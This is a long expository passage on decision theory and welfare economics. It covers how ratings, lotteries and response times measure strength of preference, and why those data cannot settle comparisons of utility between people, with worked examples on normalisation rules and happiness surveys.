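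Another problem was that the ratings depended on which other states were on the list. Both groups rated the milder state, but the other states on their lists differed. Its average rating was 0.62 when three states on the list were better and two were worse, and 0.71 when two were better and three were worse. The gamble values for this state did not differ significantly between the groups. No fixed curve can convert ratings into gamble values if changing the list changes only the ratings. Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee, in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*, cite such effects as a reason to doubt that ratings reveal strength of preference.

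Different kinds of gamble can also give different results. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* compares the standard gamble with questions in which both options are risky. Under expected utility theory, both methods should give the same values, but the standard gamble gave substantially higher ones. A gap between the results of a rating and a gamble is therefore poor evidence of a separate attitude to risk until the researcher has compared different kinds of gamble.

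### Slider judgments and response times

Strength judgments can conflict with expected utility even when both concern the same lotteries. Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond choice*, had 138 people choose between pairs of lotteries and show on a slider how much better their choice was. One group compared £12 for certain with a 20 percent chance of £25. In another pair, they compared a coin toss between £25 and £12 with a 60 percent chance of £25. Writing u for utility and setting u(£0) = 0, the gaps are

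u(£12) − 0.2·u(£25) and 0.5·u(£12) − 0.1·u(£25).

The second gap is exactly half the first, whatever the two utilities are. But people reported a stronger preference in the second pair. On a scale from 1 (the safer option is very much better) to 8 (the riskier option is very much better), the averages were 3.0 for the first pair and 2.3 for the second. So the slider did not measure differences in expected utility.

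Some people may have used the ratings to report confidence instead of strength of preference. Participants gave the most extreme rating 1,359 times, and 883 of these ratings were for pairs in which one lottery was better in every respect, sometimes only slightly. A person can be certain that £16 is better than £15 without caring much about the extra pound. In later work, Butler and colleagues found that an introductory example helped people distinguish confidence from strength of preference.

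Fewer studies have tested response times in this way. In *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (2023), Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people had learned how often each of six symbols won a fixed reward. They estimated the symbols' utilities from choices and response times, using a drift-diffusion model that assumed no particular relationship between utility and the chance of winning. The estimates rose in a straight line with that chance, as expected utility predicts. In a second experiment, which used cash values instead of chances, the relationship curved slightly upwards.

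This supports treating drift as proportional to the difference in utility, at least when people are trying to win as much as possible. However, the researchers compared their estimates with values set by the experimenters, not with people's own ratings. People also chose between two good options faster than the model predicted, which could make some preferences look stronger than they are.

Adding response times can also shift an estimate based on choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) estimates how patiently each of 100 people chose between rewards at different delays. Nearly 90 percent of them appeared more patient when response times were included. The paper explains this as a slight underestimate of patience when only choices are used. The response-time model could also be leaving out something that shifts most estimates in the same direction,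 so a third measurement would help distinguish the two explanations.

### A procedure for comparing the methods

A researcher who wants to know whether Ana's ratio depends on the method can proceed as follows:

1. Use the same best and worst outcomes in every method, set them at 1 and 0, and describe all outcomes in the same words. Include several outcomes between them.
2. Measure the position of B with ratings, comparisons of steps, response times and at least two kinds of lottery question. Randomise the order, and don't build one method's questions from another's answers.
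3. Repeat each method from the beginning on another day, and record how far B moves.
4. Decide in advance how large a difference between methods would matter. Count two methods as agreeing only if the margin of error around their difference lies within that limit.
5. Compare the positions of B first and convert them to ratios afterwards.

More repetitions make it possible to detect smaller disagreements between the methods. Suppose that B's position averages 0.67 both in Ana's ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between repetitions, and in her lottery answers, with a standard deviation of 0.06. With four independent repetitions of each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.08²/4 + 0.06²/4) = 0.05, so the margin of error is about 0.10. Even if the ratings are exactly right, B's position on the lottery scale could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.77, a ratio between 1:1.3 and 1:3.3.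 Sixteen repetitions of each would narrow this to between 1:1.6 and 1:2.5.

Dyer and Sarin's definitions give a quick check when the outcomes are amounts of money. Suppose Ana judges $45 to be halfway between $0 and $100 in strength of preference, but finds a sure $40 as good as a coin toss between $0 and $100. If she follows expected utility, the $5 gap means she is relatively risk-averse. But on Tversky and Kahneman's probability-weighting curve, she would treat a probability of 1/2 as about 0.42. That alone would lower her sure amount from $45 to about $38, so the gap is no evidence that she dislikes risk for its own sake.

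The pattern of disagreement suggests what to do next:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All methods put B in the same place | They measure the same thing, or share a bias | Use the common ratio for Ana |
| One method varies as much between days as the methods differ | Noisy answers | Collect more answers before drawing a conclusion |
| The standard gamble puts B higher than the tradeoff method does | Probability weighting | Estimate Ana's own weights, or rely on the tradeoff method |
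| Ratings change with the list and lottery answers don't | Ratings partly reflect rank | Replace ratings with comparisons of steps |
| Only response times disagree | Unequal noise, reading time or a curved link | Check the times against her consistency and the length of the texts |
| Lottery methods agree with each other but differ from ratings by a smooth curve | Attitude to risk, or uneven use of the rating scale | See whether comparisons of steps match the ratings or the lotteries |

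When the methods disagree, new choices can help to settle the matter, since the better scale should predict them more accurately. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, had people value snacks and then choose between them. Plain ratings predicted the choices better than stated prices did, although only the prices had real consequences. But most choices can be predicted from the order of a person's preferences alone, so this test provides little evidence about ratios unless it includes lotteries or repeated choices between close options.

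In the last pattern, if Ana's comparisons of steps match the lotteries, the rating scale is probably uneven. If they match the ratings, she may be relatively risk-averse, and the right scale depends on the purpose. Her lottery utilities better predict which gambles she will accept. Her comparisons of steps are more direct evidence of how much more she wants B than C when no risk is involved.

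## Why the data do not show whose preference is stronger

Suppose all the methods put the ratio of Ana's two preferences at 1:2. Ben then answers the same questions. He gives the same ratings and graded answers as Ana, chooses as consistently and as quickly, and accepts the same lotteries. These matching results do not show that he prefers B to C exactly as much as she does.

Two people can have the same ratio between their preferences even if one person's preferences are stronger. Suppose both people's utilities belong on a single scale, and Ana's utilities for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0. Ben's could be the same, but they could also be 6, 4 and 0. The ratio of his preference for A over B to his preference for B over C would still be 1:2, although each preference would be twice as strong as hers. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes William Stanley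 Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who thought that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another. He wrote that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were in the same proportion "in all directions".

### The same data from utilities twice as large

In the ordered logit, a person's graded answers depend on the utility gap, the thresholds and the noise. Ana's gap between B and C is 2. If her threshold for "much better" is 2.5 and her noise scale is 1, she calls B much better with probability

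σ((2 − 2.5)/1) = σ(−0.5) = 37.8 percent.

If Ben's gap is 4, his threshold is 5 and his noise scale is 2, his probability is

σ((4 − 5)/2) = σ(−0.5) = 37.8 percent.

Doubling Ben's utilities, thresholds and noise together changes none of his graded answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, each point would stand for twice as much utility for Ben as for Ana. When he compares two differences in utility, the larger one is still larger after both have doubled. Prices don't show whose preference is stronger either. Ana and Ben would both pay $20 to get B instead of C if the difference is worth 2 units of utility to her and 4 to him, and a dollar is worth 0.1 units to her and 0.2 to him.

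For response times, write the drift as

v = (k/s)·(u(x) − u(y)).

Here k is the person's sensitivity, the rate at which a utility difference turns into evidence, and s is the size of the noise in that evidence. If k/s is 1 for Ana, and she prefers A to B by 1 unit of utility and B to C by 2, her drifts are 1 and 2. If k/s is 1/2 for Ben and his utility gaps are 2 and 4, his drifts are the same as hers. If they also have the same boundary (in units of noise) and non-decision time, he chooses as consistently and as quickly as she does. Fitting every response instead of the averages doesn't help, because the whole distribution of response times depends only on the drift, the boundary and the non-decision time.

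Lotteries involve neither thresholds nor sensitivity, but they don't determine the unit of utility either. Ana finds B as good as a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise when 3p = 2, and Ben does when 6p = 4, so p = 2/3 for both. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by two doubles the expected utility of every lottery, so he ranks them as before. This is also true if he weights probabilities, because the weighted sums double too.

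The table puts the methods together. Nobody can observe the quantities in the first six rows directly.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of A, B and C | 3, 2, 0 | 6, 4, 0 |
| Thresholds between grades | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Noise in graded answers | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity divided by noise, k/s | 1 | 1/2 |
| Boundary, in units of noise | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of a dollar | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Calls B "much better" than C | 37.8% | 37.8% |
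| Average decision time, B over C | 0.48 s | 0.48 s |
| Chance of A that is as good as B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Most they would pay for B instead of C | $20 | $20 |

Combining the methods can improve the measurement of one person's preferences, but it doesn't help to compare the strength of two people's preferences. If we multiply Ben's utilities, thresholds, answer noise and utility of a dollar by any positive number λ, and divide his k/s by λ, then λ cancels in every method's predictions. The rescaled values therefore fit the combined data as well as the original ones. With more answers from Ben, we could estimate his ratio of 1:2 more precisely, but we still couldn't narrow down λ.

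This result depends on the premise that thresholds, noise and sensitivity may differ between people. If Ben's k/s had to equal Ana's, equal drifts would mean equal gaps, and λ would have to be 1. List proves a more general version. He supposes that we know how each person ranks all options and lotteries, and that we can observe some sign that rises with the size of a utility difference, such as facial expressions, brain activity or how spontaneously a person chooses. If everyone converts utility differences into the sign in the same way, the data determine how one person's gains compare with another's. If the conversion may differ between people, we can multiply one person's utilities by ten, divide that person's rate of conversion by ten, and fit the data equally well.

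Researchers can easily make this assumption without saying that it is an assumption about people. For example, when Echenique and colleagues average preferences over many people, they set each person's drift equal to the utility difference, which gives everyone the same k/s.

We have good reason to doubt that the conversion, k, is the same for everyone. It isn't even constant for one person, since looking at one option for longer can change Ana's drift without changing what she wants. So k can presumably differ between Ana and Ben too.

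### What adding utilities requires

Suppose a clinic can treat either Ana or Ben, but not both. Treatment would give Ana outcome A and Ben outcome B, and whoever goes untreated gets outcome C. The clinic wants to make the choice with the larger total utility.

| | Ben's utilities are 3, 2, 0 | Ben's utilities are 6, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Ana (she gets A, he gets C) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
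| Treat Ben (she gets C, he gets B) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

The clinic should treat Ana if λ is below 1.5 and Ben if it is above 1.5, but their ratings, response times and lottery choices don't show whether λ is above or below 1.5.

The clinic doesn't need to know where Ben's zero is. If we add 100 to all of his utilities, both totals rise by 100 and their order stays the same. In general, when each person i has an arbitrary constant cᵢ, the constants cancel from the difference between the totals for two options, x and y:

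Σ(uᵢ(x) + cᵢ) − Σ(uᵢ(y) + cᵢ) = Σ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)).

Adding utilities therefore requires comparable units but not comparable zeros. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show how closely the two go together. They consider rules that turn people's utilities into one ranking of at least three options for the whole group, and they impose these conditions:

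- If nobody is worse off with x than with y and someone is better off, x ranks higher.
- The ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- Swapping the names of the people makes no difference.
- Changing each person's zero separately, or everyone's unit by the same factor, makes no difference.

Ranking options by total utility is the only rule that meets all four conditions. If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's unit changes separately, any rule that meets the first two conditions has to be a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always decide. The rule can't weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss by size, because changing Ben's unit would change the answer.

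A clinic that gives priority to the worst-off person has to compare levels of utility rather than units, because it needs to know whether Ana or Ben would be worse off untreated. The data don't show this either, since adding a constant to all of Ben's utilities leaves his answers unchanged.

### Seconds and words that everyone shares

A second is the same length for Ana and Ben, and List grants that everyone's responses are on a common scale. But the clinic has to compare utilities, and nobody observes how utility turns into seconds. Two mercury thermometers can differ in a similar way. If one has a narrower tube, a degree of warming might raise its mercury by 2 millimetres and the other's by only 1. When the mercury rises 10 millimetres in both, the second has warmed twice as much, even though a millimetre is the same length for both. We could discover this by putting both thermometers in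 the same water, but there is no known way to give Ana and Ben the same amount of utility and see how each responds.

Physiological measurements have the same problem as response times. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) remarked that testing people's blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". To compare people's preferences using brain scans, we would have to assume that a given level of activity means the same utility for everyone, which is again an assumption about how to convert a measurement into utility.

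Shared words aren't much better evidence of whose preference is stronger. Ana and Ben may both give A ten out of ten and describe it as perfect, but the range from zero to ten may cover twice as much utility for him as for her. They use such phrases in similar circumstances because they learned them from situations that other people could also observe, but this doesn't show that the same word goes with the same strength of preference.

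Asking two people which of them cares more doesn't settle it either. Robbins argues that if we disagree about whether someone prefers n to m, we can ask that person or watch them choose. But if we disagree about whether a person with £1,000 a year gets more satisfaction at the margin than someone with £2,000, asking them is no use, because each may claim to get more and each knows only their own satisfaction.

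### Meaningless, a value judgment, or unknown

People have drawn three conclusions from the rescaling argument. One is Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". On this view, there is no fact about whether λ is 1 or 2, just as there is no fact about whether a pencil's length is a whole number until we choose a unit.

This conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a claim is meaningless if no observation could test it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* connects early doubts about numerical utility with a wider movement that held this view. Philosophers have since largely abandoned it, partly because many good scientific claims can be tested only together with other assumptions. The claim that Ben's preferences are twice as strong as Ana's is like this. It predicts nothing by itself, but together with the assumption that their sensitivities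 are equal, it predicts that his drifts are twice hers.

Some comparisons between people also seem too obvious to be meaningless. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of a man who donates $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. He loses far less than the child can expect to gain. If such comparisons were meaningless, this claim would be no more true than its opposite.

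Robbins concluded instead that such comparisons are "essentially normative". He was attacking a popular argument for redistributing income. The more money a person has, the less an extra pound matters to them. Supporters of redistribution inferred that an extra pound matters less to the rich than to the poor, so moving it from rich to poor would raise total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the premise about one person but objected that it doesn't support the conclusion about two. A rich man who gets more satisfaction from everything may get more from his last pound than a poor man gets from his.

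To show that comparing people's satisfaction isn't scientific, Robbins imagined someone who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We could call this view hateful, but we couldn't refute it or prove our own. Robbins thought that Western democracies treat people as equally capable of satisfaction because they find it convenient or think it right, not because anyone has measured people's capacity for it.

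The example is powerful, but it confuses how much satisfaction a person gets with how much that satisfaction should count. People who believe in equality might want to weigh everyone's interests equally even if some people did feel ten times as much satisfaction. Robbins may be right that setting a public budget requires a value judgment, but that doesn't make it a value judgment to say that torture is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another.

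List distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. The evidence underdetermines a claim if it is consistent with the claim but doesn't imply it. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, no fact makes it true or false. The rescaling argument shows only that these data underdetermine λ. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the related point that the evidence may be too weak to settle a comparison and still leave no doubt that there is a fact to settle.

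List also argues that comparisons are possible even if they are indeterminate, and draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no evidence about the speaker's behaviour could settle which. People still translate, by relying on conventions and preferring simple translations. List suggests that we can likewise compare utilities if we add a principle to the evidence. One option is to decide that certain outcomes count equally for everyone, which is the idea behind normalisation rules. Another is to assume that everyone converts utility into behaviour in the same way.

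Such a principle might not have to settle every comparison. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models comparisons that rank some people's situations but leave others unranked. For example, the clinic could treat Ana without knowing the exact value of λ if it had grounds for thinking that λ lay between 0.8 and 1.3.

### Harsanyi's argument from similarity

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave a reason for assuming that people convert utility in the same way. If two people behave alike in every relevant respect we can observe, he wrote, it is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis" that they differ in some hidden way. Scientists don't suppose that two samples of copper with the same observable properties have different inner natures. By the same standard, we should set λ at 1 for Ana and Ben.

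List distinguishes two ways to read this. It could be a claim about the world, for instance that the same brain states always produce the same utility, or advice about method, that we shouldn't suppose a difference without a reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a sceptical reply to the advice, that there is "no scientific reason to postulate anything at all". If nothing we observe depends on λ, a scientist can leave its value open instead of setting it at 1.

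The sceptic's reply is fair for a scientist who only wants to predict what Ben will do. But the clinic has to treat someone, so it can't leave λ open, and for its purpose λ = 1 seems a more reasonable starting point than λ = 2. It also need not be a coincidence if Ben's thresholds are exactly twice Ana's and his sensitivity exactly half. Suppose that people set their threshold for "much better" in proportion to the range of outcomes they are used to, and that the speed of their evidence depends on how large a gap is relative to that range. Someone with utilities twice as large would then have thresholds twice as high and half the sensitivity. There is some evidence of this for ratings, which Bleichrodt and Johannesson found to depend on what else was on the list.

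In practice, two people's data rarely match. Suppose that Ben gives the same graded answers as Ana but has drifts of 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 2. If they have the same thresholds and answer noise, his preferences are as strong as hers. If they have the same sensitivity, his are twice as strong. These assumptions can't both be true, so Ana and Ben must differ in thresholds, answer noise or sensitivity, and Harsanyi's principle doesn't show which. It gives a clear answer only when two people's data are the same, or when we have already decided which kind of data to trust.

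### Imagining being each person

Harsanyi also proposed that, to judge fairly between two policies, you could imagine having an equal chance of being put in the place of each person they affect. He argues, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, that a rational person would then rank the policies by the average of everyone's utilities, because that average is the expected utility of the imagined lottery.

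Suppose that Cleo judges the clinic's choice in this way. Treating Ana gives Cleo an even chance of being Ana with A or Ben with C, and treating Ben gives her an even chance of being Ana with C or Ben with B. If she respects their own preferences, her expected utilities for these lotteries differ by

½·3 − ½·2λ = 1.5 − λ.

Her choice therefore shows whether she takes λ to be above or below 1.5. With enough such choices, we could work out the exact value she uses, but we would only be learning about Cleo. If she is trying to judge how much Ana and Ben gain, she needs to know λ before she can choose, and she has the same data as everyone else. If she is only expressing her own taste for one life or the other, someone else may choose differently.

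Philosophers call Cleo's attitudes extended preferences, meaning preferences between being one person, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and being another. Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, builds on Harsanyi's idea to explain how comparisons between people are possible. One worry is that Cleo can't be Ana, so it may make no sense for her to prefer being Ana. Greaves and Lederman reply that people often prefer what they know isn't the case, as when a sick person prefers to be well. A deluded man can also believe that he is the philosopher David Hume without believing anything incoherent about Hume. Greaves and Lederman see no special problem in wanting to be someone else, but they object to Adler's account because it treats an extended preference as a judgment that one person is better off than another. Such a judgment is a belief about the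 comparison, but the aim was to base the comparison on preferences.

If everyone had the same extended preferences, Cleo's choice would be as good as anyone's. Harsanyi argued that they do. People's tastes differ because their genes and upbringing differ, so he proposed including those causes in the description of each life. He thought everyone would rank the lives the same way once the descriptions were complete.

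Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects this argument. Elsewhere he says that the argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman illustrate the point with an example of his. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Suppose we describe the complete lives of an academic who values academic work and a banker who values wealth, including everything that gave each of them those values. Olga may still prefer the academic's life and Neil the banker's, because their own upbringings shaped how they rank the descriptions, even though the descriptions include someone else's upbringing. Broome concludes that preferences alone can't support comparisons between people, so we should also look elsewhere for information about well-being.

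Without agreement, someone has to combine the different extended preferences, and this can go badly wrong. Greaves and Lederman show how with a pattern that fits Ana and Ben. Each prefers A to B for themselves. Suppose that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana with B than Ben with A, and would also rather be Ben with B than Ana with A. If we respect both each person's preferences about their own life and every unanimous preference, then

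Ana is better off with A than with B. Ana with B is better off than Ben with A. Ben is better off with A than with B, and Ben with B is better off than Ana with A.

The ranking is circular. This can happen because Ana can think that Ben's life would go better with B, even though he prefers A. We could rule it out by requiring everyone to rank Ben's outcomes as he does, but real people don't always do this. For example, Olga might think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had them, she would want them to go unsatisfied.

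Greaves and Lederman consider whether ideal information and rationality would remove such disagreements. If ideally informed and rational people could still disagree about whether it is better to be Ana with A or Ben with B, a single dissenter would make the two incomparable, and a large population nearly always has one. Full rationality might instead require everyone to prefer whatever is in fact better for the person living the life. The account would then be circular, since it would explain what is better by what ideal people prefer, and count people as ideal only if they preferred what is better. The companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommends a way of combining different extended preferences in which the ranking of two lives can also depend on other lives, but this doesn't remove the circularity or the disagreement.

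Greaves and Lederman suggest other approaches for people who want to base well-being on preferences. One is to use the structure of each person's own ranking, for example by counting how many places apart two outcomes are. Another is to accept that strengths of preference are simply comparable between people, as we seem to assume when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. λ would then have a true value for Ana and Ben, but their ratings, response times and lottery choices would be the same whatever that value was.

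## Assumptions that put several people on one scale

Ana's and Ben's data don't determine λ, the factor by which all of Ben's utilities could be larger than Ana's. To set λ, a researcher has to assume that something is the same for both of them: the range of their utilities, the smallest difference they notice, the way they use an answer scale, or the rate at which a utility difference turns into evidence. Because their data match, each of these assumptions sets λ at 1, and the clinic treats Ana. When people's data differ, the assumptions can give conflicting answers.

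### Giving everyone the same range or spread

The best-known normalisation rule is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's worst option a utility of 0 and everyone's best option a utility of 1. Suppose that Ana and Ben have to share one of four new options, and that the rule gives them these utilities:

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
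| Sum | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum after dividing by each person's standard deviation | 2.25 | 2.54 | 1.27 | 2.00 |

Adding the utilities selects X. Variance normalisation first divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ana and 0.39 for Ben. This gives Ben's utilities more weight relative to Ana's, so adding them now selects Y.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argue for the zero-one rule in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They start from Kenneth Arrow's conditions for turning individual rankings into a group ranking, which no rule can meet all at once. One of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken the conditions, mainly by letting the group's ranking depend on how strongly people prefer one option to the other. They prove that, for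 preferences over lotteries, the only rule that meets the weakened conditions is to put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them.

According to a passage that Dhillon and Mertens quote, Arrow's condition has to be dropped because evidence that one person's preference between two options is stronger than another person's must come from comparing those options with other options. Ana's lottery answers are evidence of this kind, since she showed how strongly she prefers A to B by accepting some risk of C. Dropping the condition also avoids the dictatorship in d'Aspremont and Gevers's result, which relies on a similar condition.

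The drawback is that options nobody would choose can change the group's choice. If the group also considers an option V, which Ana values at −1 and Ben at 0, Ana's range doubles, so the zero-one rule halves the differences between her other options. Her utilities for X and Y become 1 and 0.5, and the sums become 1.1 and 1.5. The group switches from X to Y, even though V has the lowest total of all the options and neither person has changed their mind about X or Y.

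The choice of rule is also hard to defend. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare rules that set some statistic equal for everyone. They mainly discuss how someone who is unsure which moral theory is right could compare the theories' verdicts, but the problem has the same form for people. They quote Amartya Sen's objection that other rules look just as fair as the zero-one rule, such as setting the worst option at 0 and making the utilities of all options add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalise the distance from the mean to the best option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add three rules of their own, which are the last three in this table:

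| What the rule makes equal | Factor for Ben's utilities | Selects |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best (zero-one rule) | 1.00 | X |
| Distance from mean to best (Sepielli) | 0.83 | X |
| Distance from worst to mean (Sen) | 1.25 | Y |
| Standard deviation | 1.27 | Y |
| Average distance from the median | 1.43 | Y |
| Average difference between two options | 1.18 | Y |

The middle column shows the factor λ by which each rule multiplies Ben's utilities if Ana's stay as they are. The total is 1 + 0.1λ for X and λ for Y, so Y wins if λ is above 1.11.

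Cotton-Barratt and colleagues choose between the rules by asking which gives everyone an equal say. They define an equal say in two ways and look for the rules that follow from each definition under reasonable assumptions. The first definition leads to variance normalisation, the zero-one rule and the median rule, and the second leads to variance normalisation and the average-difference rule. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation because it is the only rule that follows from both.

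Even if this argument succeeds, it is about how much influence each person should have, not who cares more. If Ana is choosing between flavours of ice cream and Ben between medical treatments, a rule that gives them equal ranges gives her favourite flavour the same weight as his best treatment. The rules also have an odd consequence near indifference. Someone who likes all options equally has no effect on the result, but someone with the slightest preference counts as much as anyone else.

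Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reduce the first problem by normalising over all the situations a decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each one is. Ice cream flavours would then take up only a small part of Ana's range. They also show that any rule applied to one situation at a time can produce a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. With only two options, for example, the zero-one rule gives every preference the same strength and so amounts to majority voting. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, each ranking in the cycle has a majority of two to one. Normalising over all situations avoids such cycles, but it requires utilities for far more outcomes and still assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall.

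People can also gain by lying under these rules. Under variance normalisation, Ana can get X instead of Y by pretending to value W at 0. Her standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.43, which raises the total for X to 2.56, just above the 2.54 for Y. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the project, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship can be manipulated by lying and depends on irrelevant alternatives.

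People's answers can't show that their ranges are really unequal, because the rule would make them equal anyway. But a researcher can test how much the result depends on the rule by trying several statistics and removing options that nobody would choose. If the winner changes, as it does here, the rule's apparent fairness isn't enough to justify the decision.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation, which is a form of variance normalisation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a utility function by a constant loses no information. That is true of one person's preferences, but dividing five labellers' figures by five different numbers changes how much each labeller counts. The rescaling makes sense if the labellers are all estimating one developer's preferences, which is how Whitfill and Slocum describe the goal. If the labellers'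 own preferences are supposed to count, the rescaling removes any overall difference in how strong those preferences are.

A labeller's standard deviation also depends on which questions they get. Someone who happened to get more medical questions would state larger payments, and dividing by the standard deviation would shrink them. Giving everyone the same questions would solve this. Whitfill and Slocum are reassured that the rescaled payments form a smooth distribution with a single peak, but this check could easily miss someone who cares twice as much, because the division gives every labeller the same spread. Leaving the payments in dollars would avoid the division, but would assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

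### Counting the differences a person can notice

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person reliably detects. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using it as a common unit, so that the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure counts the same whoever experiences it. If Ana can distinguish 30 steps between C and A and Ben can distinguish 10, then by this measure the move from C to A is worth three times as much to her as to him.

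A researcher could define Ana's just-noticeable difference as the utility gap at which she picks the better option 75 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gap is s·ln 3, or about 1.1 times her noise scale s. Setting everyone's just-noticeable difference equal therefore means setting everyone's noise scale equal.

Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, defended this unit in 1975 with the principle that a group should prefer a change if at least half its members notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss. Suppose a change gives Ana one noticeable step and takes slightly less than one step from Ben. Ana notices her gain but Ben doesn't notice his loss, so the group should prefer the change. The same is true with their roles reversed. If the group ranks options by a weighted sum of utilities, one step must therefore have the same weight for both people.

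This unit improves on equal ranges because it doesn't depend on which other options are on the list, and it lets one person have more at stake than another. But Ng's principle is questionable, because unnoticed losses can add up. If the group makes a hundred such changes in a row, Ben loses nearly a hundred steps, which he would certainly notice.

A more basic objection is that someone who makes finer distinctions doesn't necessarily care more about the outcome. A trained wine taster may distinguish 30 grades of wine where a beginner distinguishes three, but this doesn't show that the taster cares ten times as much about getting the best bottle. Learning to tell similar wines apart in a tasting course also doesn't by itself make someone's preferences stronger.

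Suppose that Ana's choices follow a drift-diffusion model in which the drift equals the difference in utility between two options. With a boundary of 1, she picks the better option 75 percent of the time when the difference is 0.55. If she becomes more careful and doubles her boundary, a difference of 0.27 is enough. Her just-noticeable difference has halved, so the rule now gives her preferences twice the weight, even though she is only taking longer to decide.

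Researchers can measure the same person's just-noticeable differences before and after practice, and with and without time pressure. If the number of these steps between C and A changes while the person's choices between lotteries stay the same, the number reflects skill or care as well as strength of preference.

### Assuming that people use answers in the same way

Researchers often compare groups by averaging people's survey answers about how happy they are. The General Social Survey in the United States, for example, offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers usually assume that everyone moves from one answer to the next at the same level of happiness. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) explains that even if this is true, almost no findings about average happiness follow from the answers, as Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019.

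Suppose that people call themselves happy if their happiness is above 0 and unhappy if it is below 0, and that 80 percent of group 1 and 60 percent of group 2 call themselves happy. If all the happy people are at 1 and all the unhappy people are at −1, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2. If the unhappy people in group 1 are at −10 instead, that group's average falls to −1.2, below group 2's, but nobody's answer changes. With only two possible answers, we can be certain that group 1 is happier on average only if everyone in it says "happy" and everyone in group 2 says "unhappy".

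Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang found that other plausible shapes, similar to the distribution of incomes, can reverse the standard results. For example, suppose a model with bell curves gives group 1 a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group 2 a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If each person's true happiness is e raised to the power of the model's value, people stay in the same order and their answers don't change. But the averages become 4.5 for group 1 and 6.9 for group 2, so group 2 is now happier.

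Liu and Netzer use response times to find out where people are within each answer category. They assume that someone with happiness h and threshold τ responds in a time c(|h − τ|), where c is a decreasing function that everyone shares. Let H₁(t) be the share of group 1 that has answered "happy" by time t and U₁(t) the share that has answered "unhappy", with H₂(t) and U₂(t) for group 2. Group 1 is at least as happy on average if

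U₁(t) − U₂(t) ≤ H₁(t) − H₂(t) for every t.

In the example where the unhappy people in group 1 are at −10, they would respond first. At very short response times, the left-hand side would be 0.2 and the right-hand side 0. The condition would fail, and the researcher would know not to rely on the answers alone.

Liu and Netzer surveyed about 8,000 people online to test whether faster answers reflect stronger feelings. Participants answered seven questions about their happiness, preferences and attitudes, and then refined each answer, for example from "rather happy" to "very happy" or "moderately happy". In all 28 comparisons, those who chose the stronger version had given their first answer faster on average, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1 percent level.

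When survey questions had two possible answers, Liu and Netzer could use response times to rank the group averages in every comparison they made about attitudes to risk and satisfaction with work and social life, but they often couldn't for patience. When questions had three possible answers, they couldn't rank any groups. A slow middle answer could come from someone near either threshold, so response times give little information about people who chose it.

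The method still assumes that the groups have the same threshold and the same function c. Some people are slower at reading and clicking, so Liu and Netzer divide each person's response time by the time they took to state their marital status. This corrects for general speed, but not for how much a given difference in happiness speeds up an answer. Everyone in group 2 could therefore still be twice as far from the threshold as they seem.

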